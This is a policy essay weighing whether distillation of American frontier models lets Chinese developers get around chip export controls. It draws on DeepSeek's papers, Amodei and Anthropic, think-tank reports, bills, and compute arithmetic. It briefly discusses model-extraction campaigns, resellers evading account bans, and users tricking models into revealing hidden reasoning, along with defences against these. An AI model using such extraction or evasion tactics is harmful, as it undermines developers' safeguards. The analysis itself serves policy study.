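# The distillation objection to chip export controls after DeepSeek

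## The case for chip controls and the objection from distillation

Chip export controls are US rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Developers train and run AI models on these chips, so the supply of chips largely determines how much compute (computing power) a country's AI companies have. The US government hopes that Chinese companies with less compute will build weaker models. The distillation objection is that a company short of chips can still build a strong model by training it on the answers of an American one. The objection became more widespread in January 2025, after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this.

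### What the controls restrict

The US Commerce Department issued the main rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The rules define restricted chips by performance thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that they also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the Dutch company ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

The first version of the controls had a large gap. It barred Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 to China, so Nvidia designed a variant the rules allowed, the H800, with slower links between chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, judges that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's workloads, and that real restrictions began only in October 2023, when Washington banned the H800 too. Nvidia then made a slower chip for China, the H20,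 which it could still sell there in January 2025.

Policy has since swung back and forth. President Trump scrapped the Biden administration's last and widest chip rule in May 2025. Around the turn of 2026 his administration relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H200, a stronger relative of the H100, and put a 25 per cent tariff on it. Meanwhile, Congress was pushing for tighter controls with a bill to make companies verify where their chips end up. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls these presidential decisions erratic. In November 2026 Washington announced that it would tighten China's access again.

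### Distillation and DeepSeek's two models

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The analyst Ben Thompson described the procedure in his newsletter Stratechery on 27 January 2025. The developer sends inputs to the teacher, records the outputs, and trains the student on that record. Companies routinely distill their own models. An outsider has to use a chat window or the API, the paid interface that software uses to send questions to a model and receive its answers.

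Distillation can require little data. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the developer pays for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer many times. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models.

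DeepSeek, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024. V3's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The company reported that the whole training run used 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

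DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. To build it, DeepSeek took V3's base model and added reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. DeepSeek trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and a set format. R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 itself also learned from thousands of worked examples. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed on a par with o1, until then the only notable reasoning model on the market, and let anyone download it. A week after the release, technology stocks lost almost $1 trillion in one day.

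### Amodei's argument

Many people took this as proof that the chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, replied before the end of the month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His argument starts from scaling, the pattern that models improve smoothly as training compute increases, other things equal. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

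Meanwhile, the cost of a given level of capability falls as engineers find better designs and chips improve. An innovation that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guesses that these improvements together cut costs about fourfold a year. He argues that companies put the savings into bigger models, because a smarter model is worth so much to them, so total spending keeps rising and cheaper training does not mean fewer chips.

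By his estimate, V3 fit the existing trend of training costs falling fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars, so an equally good model should by then have cost a third to a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker than Sonnet, by a factor of about two on the scaling curve, so a training cost about one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. He also did not think DeepSeek was especially short of chips. According to press reports, it had 50,000 chips of the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Those would have cost about $1 billion, and he guessed that the major US companies had only two or three times as many.

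R1 needs a different explanation, since it caught up with o1 within months. Amodei argues that reasoning training was new and companies were still spending so little on it that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. At this temporary "crossover point", as he calls it, any company with a strong pretrained model could afford to make a good reasoning model. He expected that to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

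Amodei based his case for export controls on a forecast. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026–2027. American companies would have the chips. He argued that China could not soon make good enough chips itself, and could not smuggle in enough of them, because a country can hide $1 billion of trade but not easily $10 billion or $100 billion. Only well-enforced controls, then, could keep China from getting millions of chips. If they did, the United States and its allies would for a time be the only ones with such AI. He thought even a temporary lead might become lasting, since AI can help build better AI.

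In his first footnote, Amodei takes no position on the reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, and accepts the company's own account of how it trained. The omission is understandable in an essay about costs, but it matters a good deal. By July 2026 Anthropic wanted to stop industrial-scale distillation as well as restrict chips.

Amodei answers people impressed by DeepSeek's efficiency by saying that both sides will get it. A company's effective compute can be written as *E* = *m* × *C*, where *C* is the compute it has and *m* is the multiplier it gets from good ideas. If ideas spread, *m* is roughly equal everywhere, so it cancels when two companies are compared and leaves the ratio of their chips. With distillation, *m* no longer cancels, because the follower receives a gain that grows with the leader's spending, while the leader has no stronger model to learn from and gets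 nothing comparable. Amodei's argument needs the premise that a company must use its own compute to reach frontier capability, and he does not defend that premise in the essay.

### The accusation of January 2025

The reports that Amodei set aside were only days old. On 28 January David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled knowledge out of OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. OpenAI said more cautiously that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models".

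Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reported the most specific claim, citing unnamed people. They said that security researchers at Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, had seen individuals extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. The researchers believed these individuals might have links to DeepSeek, and Microsoft notified OpenAI. On 30 January, O'Brien and Chan's *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence. OpenAI and US authorities both repeated the accusation in 2026.

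Even if the Microsoft story is accurate, it doesn't establish what the data were or whether DeepSeek used any of them to train V3 or R1. The timing would allow this, since DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. But o1 showed users only a final answer and hid its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the answer, so an API customer could not simply have copied the material most useful for training another model to reason.

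Other observers argued from motive. Thompson wrote that it would be odd if DeepSeek had not distilled. In April, the University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) similarly concluded that distillation was likely, because a developer that forgoes it must pay human annotators for expensive tuning, but that certainty was most likely impossible.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). In the supplement, the company states that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic (machine-made) data added. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. According to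 Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the researchers also told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so nobody outside can check this. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, could not be fully sure, but thought that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work had shown that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples. That is probably the best evidence on the point, and it favours Amodei's explanation of R1, but it does not prove that DeepSeek distilled nothing. The objection is also not settled by DeepSeek's conduct, because the question for the chip controls is whether Chinese companies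 in general can close the gap through distillation.

### The objection in a strong and a weak form

Set out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. Anyone who can get access to a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time, can collect its outputs in bulk.
2. A student trained on those outputs gains most of the teacher's capability for a small part of the compute that went into the teacher.
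3. The companies that sell access cannot reliably prevent this.
4. Chinese companies can therefore stay close behind the American frontier, however few chips they have.
5. Chip controls are worth their cost only if they keep Chinese companies well behind.
6. The United States should therefore drop the controls.

This is the strong form of the objection. The weak form is only that a student model gains something substantial from its teacher, which makes the controls less effective and the American lead shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. People can hold this view without deciding whether the controls are worth keeping, and most who hold it want to keep them.

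The claim that companies cannot prevent distillation had support from the start. At the end of January 2025, Reuters collected industry opinions, published in The Business Standard as *Why blocking China's DeepSeek from using US AI may be difficult*. DeepSeek had shown that fewer than a million samples from a strong model could drastically improve a smaller one, and traffic on that scale is hard to spot among hundreds of millions of users. Jonathan Ross, chief executive of the AI computing company Groq, had blocked all Chinese internet addresses but expected people to get around the block. But DeepSeek's result concerned small students, so it is little evidence that a student can come near a frontier teacher, which the strong form of the objection depends on.

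The strong form appears mostly in the writing of people who reject it, and the argument they describe usually rests on efficiency. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) answers commentators who called the controls futile because DeepSeek trained its models cheaply. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answers the view that efficiency breakthroughs mean the controls "have backfired and must be lifted". It is hard to find a named critic who calls for repeal because of distillation.

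Two well-known critiques are easy to mistake for the distillation objection. In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 29 January 2025), John Villasenor argues that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, so the controls may be speeding up China's progress. He does not mention distillation, and he asks for a "more rational approach" to the controls without calling for their abolition. In April 2026 Chatham House argued that controls alone will largely fail because of smuggling, better algorithms and the growing importance of wide AI adoption. It wants additional controls, including limits on who may query a model and how many queries they may send. Those limits would hamper distillation, but Chatham House does not present them as a remedy for it. Amodei has a direct reply to the efficiency argument in both critiques, which is that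 American companies will adopt the same efficiency gains.

People who do start from distillation tend to make only the weak form of the objection. Thompson argued in January 2025 that the leading companies bear the whole cost of training at the frontier while everyone else rides free on it. But he doubts the chip ban for other reasons, chiefly that its earlier rounds seem to have prompted DeepSeek's innovations, and he grants that the United States is justified in withholding chips. The white paper *Beyond Export Controls* (16 July 2025) comes closer to the objection. It describes distillation as one way rivals work around American rules, but calls the controls on chips "vital". The Reuters review of November 2026 states the weak form outright, saying that China's wider use of distillation could undercut the chip curbs because its developers can draw on the capabilities of their American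 rivals. Reuters adds that distillation can neither reproduce a leading model's full capabilities nor remove the need for advanced computing power.

Supporters of the controls accept much of this objection. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation alongside chip smuggling and industrial espionage as a way Chinese developers try to overcome their shortage of compute. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes API access as a partial way around the chip restrictions and recommends that the government close that route to make the controls more effective.

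The weak form of the objection is thus compatible with Amodei's policy, but it can still damage his argument. He hoped a temporary American lead might grow into a lasting one, and that takes time. If Chinese companies can draw on each new American model soon after its release, the United States may have less time than he supposed, even if it has the millions of chips.

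## Replies from argument: what a copied model still needs chips for

Amodei left distillation out of his essay, but Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked him about it in a February 2025 interview. Amodei said he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence and could not say whether the accusation against DeepSeek was true. He treated distillation as a security problem. Models tend to pick up the mannerisms of the models they learn from, so he thought researchers could build a statistical test that compares many outputs from two models to estimate whether one learned from the other. Companies could also monitor their customers for signs of copying, and some already hid their models' reasoning traces. He admitted that users can trick a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, and he expected the problem to persist, like every other problem in cybersecurity.

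These defences don't explain why chips would still matter if copying succeeded. Amodei came closer to an explanation when Schneider asked about Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. He was less worried about renting than owning, because the United States can cut off rented chips at once, leaving the company with only the model it has already trained. A company with enough chips of its own "can make model after model". Distilled data arguably have the same limit as rented chips, since they help with one generation of models but leave the follower dependent on the teacher for the next.

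Amodei also said he hoped for a lead of about two years, the largest he thought feasible, and that American companies might use six months of it to make their own models safe. But Schneider had asked about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and had explicitly set distillation aside. If distillation cut the lead to six months, the safety work would take up all of it.

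### Whether copying itself needs chips

A year later, Anthropic connected distillation directly to the chip controls in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company accuses three Chinese developers of evading its access limits to copy Claude on an industrial scale. It argues that this undermines the controls, both because Chinese companies can close the gap by other means and because people who cannot see the copying wrongly take these companies' progress as proof that innovation has overcome the controls. Yet it concludes that distillation attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", since extraction at this scale requires advanced chips.

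If Chinese companies advanced by copying, their progress does not show that clever engineering can replace chips. This is a good reply to the argument from efficiency, but it does not answer the distillation objection, because copying that works is still a way around the controls.

The claim that extraction requires chips is weak if Anthropic means the extraction itself, because the teacher model runs on American hardware and ordinary servers can send it questions and store its answers.

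The strongest reply available to critics is that buying a model's answers through an API is a way of renting American chips. CNAS supports the controls, but its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that distillation generates training data on American infrastructure and so spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses. The teacher model can write problems and solutions, set out its reasoning, remove errors from existing data, and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Without a teacher, a company would have to do this work with its own models and chips, and weaker models would do it less well.

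Suppose a follower has compute *C*, and the teacher's hardware does work that would otherwise have required the follower to use *s* more compute. The follower can then do as much as a company with *C* + *s*. If *C* is 100 and *s* is 10, distillation adds 10%. If tighter controls cut *C* to 20 and *s* stays the same, it adds 50%. Distillation therefore helps a company proportionally more when it is short of chips. The follower would still be much worse off, with 30 units instead of 110, and it cannot raise *s* indefinitely, because it needs its own chips to train on the data it collects.

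Pretraining is the largest job the follower still has to do. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 2,300 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites as an estimate for all the worked examples in R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers. For a model of a given size, training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so imitation takes little compute once a strong base model exists. Reinforcement learning also needs the follower's chips, because the student model has to generate its own attempts even if a teacher model sets the problems and marks the answers.

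These jobs take longer with fewer chips. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would be 58 days on 2,000 chips. A base model that needed ten times as much would take 19 months on the same chips, and American companies would have released newer models by then. The follower could keep its old base model and fine-tune it on the newer models' answers, but a stronger base gains more from later training.

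A good counter to this is that China needs only one well-supplied company to do the pretraining and publish the result. The Shanghai researchers who copied o1's answers in 2024 started from a model that Alibaba had trained. CNAS makes a similar point about the gains from distillation, arguing that once one Chinese developer has absorbed them, others can freely distill from its model.

Anthropic stated its claim about chips more cautiously in May. Its paper *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for US and Chinese AI leadership, says only that Chinese companies need "a minimum threshold of compute" to distill effectively. The argument depends on how high that threshold is, but the paper gives no figure. Amodei had told ChinaTalk that the controls were never really designed to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. If that many are enough to distill well,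 the controls he had in mind would not stop Chinese companies from doing so.

Chinese companies' behaviour gives Anthropic's argument some support. In July 2026 a White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot had used both banned Nvidia chips and distillation to build its Kimi K3 model, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*, a report for the technology site The Next Web. If the official is right, Moonshot did not regard copying as a substitute for chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the official's account.

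### How much a follower's delay matters

Defenders of the controls also argue that a company that distills another company's model has to wait for that model, and so cannot take the lead. CNAS describes distillation as a way for China to remain "an even faster follower".

Following closely may be good enough, however. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, made this case in October 2026. He suspects that China would rather stay six to 12 months behind for what he estimates is 5 to 10% of the spending, let American companies exhaust themselves, and then "leapfrog" them. The controls would still obstruct that last step, because a company needs a great many chips to leap ahead, and money saved earlier cannot buy chips that Washington refuses to sell. Those savings could pay for Chinese chip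 factories, but the factories would take years to build.

Anthropic itself thinks a follower can still do harm. In the worse scenario of its May paper, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and China gains the advantage by adopting AI faster and exporting it cheaply. The company estimated the lead at the time as "at least several months" and thinks 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States cuts off illicit access to both chips and models. Anthropic in effect concedes that the leak matters, but its figures don't separate the effect of distillation from that of smuggled and rented chips.

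A student model can also surpass its teacher. Its developer can combine answers from several teachers, or keep only the answers that pass a check, such as code that runs correctly. The developer can then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student may find methods that were not in any teacher's answers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits R1's advance mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot developed its own way of making many AI agents work together. He concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it. Chinese companies can do more than copy, which weakens the case for chip controls, but the training that could take them past a teacher uses their own chips, which strengthens it.

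The importance of a few months' lead depends on what the leader can do with it. Anthropic's example is Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The short lead gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. Restricting the release also made the model harder to distill. A company can delay its rivals longer this way, but it gives up sales.

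Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that such leads matter much. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues from the history of electricity and other general-purpose technologies that armies and economies take decades to absorb them. If he is right, it matters little whether distillation shortens the American lead or chip controls lengthen it. The controls' side effects, such as pushing China to build its own advanced chip industry, would then count for more in judging them. Ding allows that AI could spread faster if it speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, so their disagreement is largely about how soon AI will transform economies and armies.

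### Chips for running the model

A company that has copied a model still needs computing time to run it, and an agent that works on a task for hours needs far more than a short chat. Amodei describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he compares to 10 million Nobel-level experts. A country that had copied the model but could run only a hundredth as many instances would have the equivalent of 100,000 experts.

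Anthropic's May paper cites an analysis projecting that the total processing performance of the chips made by the Chinese company Huawei would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The paper also argues that companies use spare compute to run experiments that lead to better training methods, and that this will matter more as AI models do more of the research. Chips for running models also help to train them, since reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempts. Amodei gave this as a reason to ban the H20, which he considered unsuitable for pretraining but good for running models.

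The obvious counterargument is that distillation makes models cheaper to run. American companies distill their own large models into small ones for this reason, and Chinese companies can do the same with other companies' models. Chinese companies also publish many of their models for download, so foreign users can run them without Chinese chips. According to CNAS, the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from Chinese developers.

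The need for chips protects an American lead in some uses of AI much better than in others. Running millions of agents to do research or office work takes an enormous number of chips, even if each agent needs fairly little computing power. A military unit that wants help with hacking, or a censor who wants to sort messages, may need only a modest number. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Chip controls can do little about small-scale uses like these once a capable model is available.

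### A second control, on access to models

Many defenders conclude from this that the chip controls should stay and that access to American models should be controlled too. Anthropic now holds this position, though it did not always. In the 2025 interview, Amodei suggested renting models to China through an API for work such as drug development, while blocking dangerous requests. That would have given Chinese customers a legal supply of outputs to copy. By February 2026, Anthropic offered no commercial access to Claude in China, on national security grounds.

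In a memorandum of 23 April 2026 known as NSTM-4, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American frontier models. According to CNAS, the memorandum promises to share information with American companies, help them defend themselves and hold the foreign entities accountable. It leaves most of the means of enforcement to be decided later.

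Congress has considered a firmer measure, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says it would close a "loophole" in the chip controls. The bill would have the State Department identify and publicly name foreign companies that extract capabilities from closed American models. Those companies could then face financial sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in October that the government had not put any Chinese developer of downloadable models on the list over distillation. The bill was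 still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it.

The think tanks also want to use existing powers. IAPS proposes using the Entity List, federal standards for defending models, and sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. It concedes that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new reading of the law. CNAS wants American companies to share warning signs, and it wants the president to start by putting financial sanctions on the middlemen who resell access and barring American companies from serving the Chinese developers involved. Developers that kept distilling would then face full financial sanctions. CNAS also notes that the Commerce Department does not currently treat answers from an API as controlled goods, so adding a company to the Entity List may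 not stop American companies from answering its questions. Congress would have to close that gap with a separate bill on remote access.

The main difficulty is that questions and answers are much harder to police than chips. Chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers, and a large cluster costs billions of dollars, while a question costs very little and can look like any other customer's. CNAS describes a market of Chinese resellers who mix distillation with ordinary requests for coding or translation, and replace accounts as companies close them. Other services spread one customer's questions across several American hosts, so no host sees the whole pattern. Amazon promises not to share its customers' inputs with model developers, so Anthropic may not see what people ask Claude through Amazon's cloud.

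Policing shipments is not easy either. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China, more than the $1 billion that Amodei thought a country could hide. Controls on access can be useful even if some people evade them. Each new American model gives companies another chance to delay copying, and the host still receives the text of the questions even when resellers disguise the customer.

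A ban on distillation itself would be much harder to justify. Fedasiuk calls it unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would instead punish the large-scale fraud used to get access. Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports H.R. 8283 but thinks the bill defines extraction too broadly, because the definition relies heavily on companies' terms of service. Such a definition would give AI companies considerable power to decide what counts as an attack.

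That power would be valuable to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. In July 2026 Anthropic called for tighter chip controls, arguing that distillation was helping Chinese companies catch up (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Supporters of open models accused the company of turning the government against them. Amodei replied that he objected to selling chips to China, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Ding questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain about copying, given that it paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

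Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it wants to sell chips to China. It argues that restrictions send customers to Huawei, and Huang has said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that beat American ones on price. Amodei grants that China will probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but considers that too late to matter. These commercial interests are the biggest problem where outsiders have to take a company's word. Anthropic identified the companies behind the copying largely from its own account records, which the public cannot inspect, but anyone can check the pretraining arithmetic against DeepSeek's published figures.

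## What experiments and estimates show about the gains

DeepSeek ran the best-known test of how much a student model gains from a teacher. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba and Meta on the 800,000 worked examples they had made while building R1. The models had 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). About 600,000 of the examples showed full reasoning on maths, code, science or logic problems, and the researchers had already removed any that reached a wrong answer. The students got no reinforcement learning, so their gains came from imitation alone.

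| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
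| Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9.3% on AIME. But that student lacked most of R1's ability, while the 32-billion-parameter student scored within about seven points of R1.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts in total. This model scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the copy trained on 800,000 examples from the stronger R1.

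The researchers concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". Their early trials also suggested that the size of the base model matters. Reinforcement learning brought no meaningful improvement on AIME in models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and the researchers saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32 billion or more.

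These results support the weak form of the distillation objection better than the strong one. The best Qwen student uses almost as many parameters per token as R1, so its pretraining was expensive, and Alibaba had already paid for it. DeepSeek also had R1's complete reasoning traces, whereas American companies now mostly hide those of their own models.

### Tests with newer teachers

Researchers have since tried newer teachers, including American ones, with very uneven results. *PassNet* (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,899 worked attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at writing compiler code, which makes other programs run faster. On this one narrow task, the Qwen model's score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, closing about 86% of the gap to frontier models, which scored 0.410.

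*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a test with a much weaker student, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta. Training on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models raised its score on simple maths problems from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, while training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. The reasoning helped far less on a harder set of problems, where the student scored 12 to 16% with it and 11% without it.

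Distillation sometimes brings the student model no gain. In an experiment for *DistillGuard* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model imitated a newer one twice its size, and the student's score on a maths test went from 68.4% to 67.8%. When the researchers trained the student on only the teacher's final answers, without its working, the score fell to 31.4%. Hiding a model's reasoning can therefore be a defence against distillation, if users cannot trick the model into revealing it.

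The student models that gained the most had almost none of the skill to begin with. A leading Chinese developer already has a strong model and wants to make it somewhat better. That is closer to the *DistillGuard* case, although the developer's teacher model would be far stronger than the one in that experiment.

### Epoch AI's estimate in compute

Benchmark scores don't show how many chips a teacher model can replace. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to estimate this. It considers companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The paper concludes that distillation can probably reduce compute needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

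Epoch AI calculates that the distilled models in DeepSeek's own experiment matched other models on GPQA Diamond with several times less pretraining compute, and on a maths benchmark with at least hundreds of times less. Because the saving varied so much between tests, Epoch AI also looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. It found that Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

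The evidence for a numerical estimate is thin, and Epoch AI calls its own conclusion a weak guess. The comparisons measure different things (pretraining compute, tokens and parameters), and nobody knows exactly how to convert between them. Olmo 3's developers used other techniques besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper bound. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its mini models, and these models often do worse at recalling facts.

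Epoch AI wrongly states in a footnote that R1's student models learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which an ordinary API customer cannot get. *DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning on text alone, so the experiment is better evidence about copying through an API than Epoch AI supposed.

If the leader has *G* times the follower's compute, and distillation multiplies the follower's effective compute by *f*, the remaining gap is *G*/*f*. For example, if the leader has ten times the compute and distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the gap shrinks to about 3.3. If tighter chip controls widened the original gap to thirtyfold, the same tripling would leave a tenfold gap.

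Tighter controls achieve less if the teacher instead adds a fixed amount of compute. If the leader has 10 units, the follower has 1 and the teacher adds 2, the leader again has 3.3 times the follower's total. Cutting the follower's own compute to a third of a unit raises that ratio only to 4.3. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

The saving may also apply to only part of a company's work. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research compute even at MiniMax and Zhipu, with experiments and other development taking the rest. If the final run accounts for 30% of research compute and distillation cuts that run's compute by two-thirds, the total falls by only 20%. Distillation could also reduce the experiments, because a follower has less to discover. MiniMax's spending fits that idea and Zhipu's doesn't, so Epoch AI considers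 the evidence inconclusive.

### What it costs to absorb the data

The cost of training on a teacher's answers is much easier to calculate. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion, somewhat fewer than the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites. For a model the size of V3, with 37 billion active parameters, one pass through 4 billion tokens takes

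6 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 9 × 10²⁰ operations.

By the same formula, pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so one pass through the distilled data adds about 0.03%. DeepSeek made two or three passes, which add less than 0.1% in total.

Training on a far larger collection would also take little compute. Anthropic says Chinese companies collected Claude output, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates its size at 150 to 400 billion tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026). He says this is enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. One pass through 400 billion tokens would take 2.7% of V3's pretraining compute, or about a day and a half on 2,000 chips, which would have needed 58 days to train V3.

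Chip controls can hardly prevent this step. Reinforcement learning also took little compute when DeepSeek built R1. R1-Zero and R1 together used 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of V3's total, including 5,000 hours to create the examples. Companies have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, and specialists disagree about whether this makes a teacher model more or less useful.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

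Lambert thinks a teacher model is less useful in reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes into generating attempts that have to be the student's own. He argues that the training has to correct the student's own tendencies, which another model's answers don't show. Distilled answers help most when a developer is starting work in a field where its model is weak.

Lambert developed this in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026). A developer might take problems from a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead, collect a frontier model's solutions, and fine-tune on them. It would still have to produce and filter more data and then run extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open projects such as Olmo have struggled to improve their training recipes by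 switching to the strongest models as teachers, and sometimes a smaller one works better. If so, keeping Chinese companies away from the newest American models would hold them back less than it seems.

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, took a similar view in June 2026. He regards distilled data as a "cold start" that gives a model its first successes, without which reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. A developer without a teacher model could use some extra compute to have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the successful attempts. Developers could also pay experts to write solutions, as American companies do, and China has plenty of experts. In his experience, it is harder to build varied practice tasks and check answers reliably. He doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese companies much.

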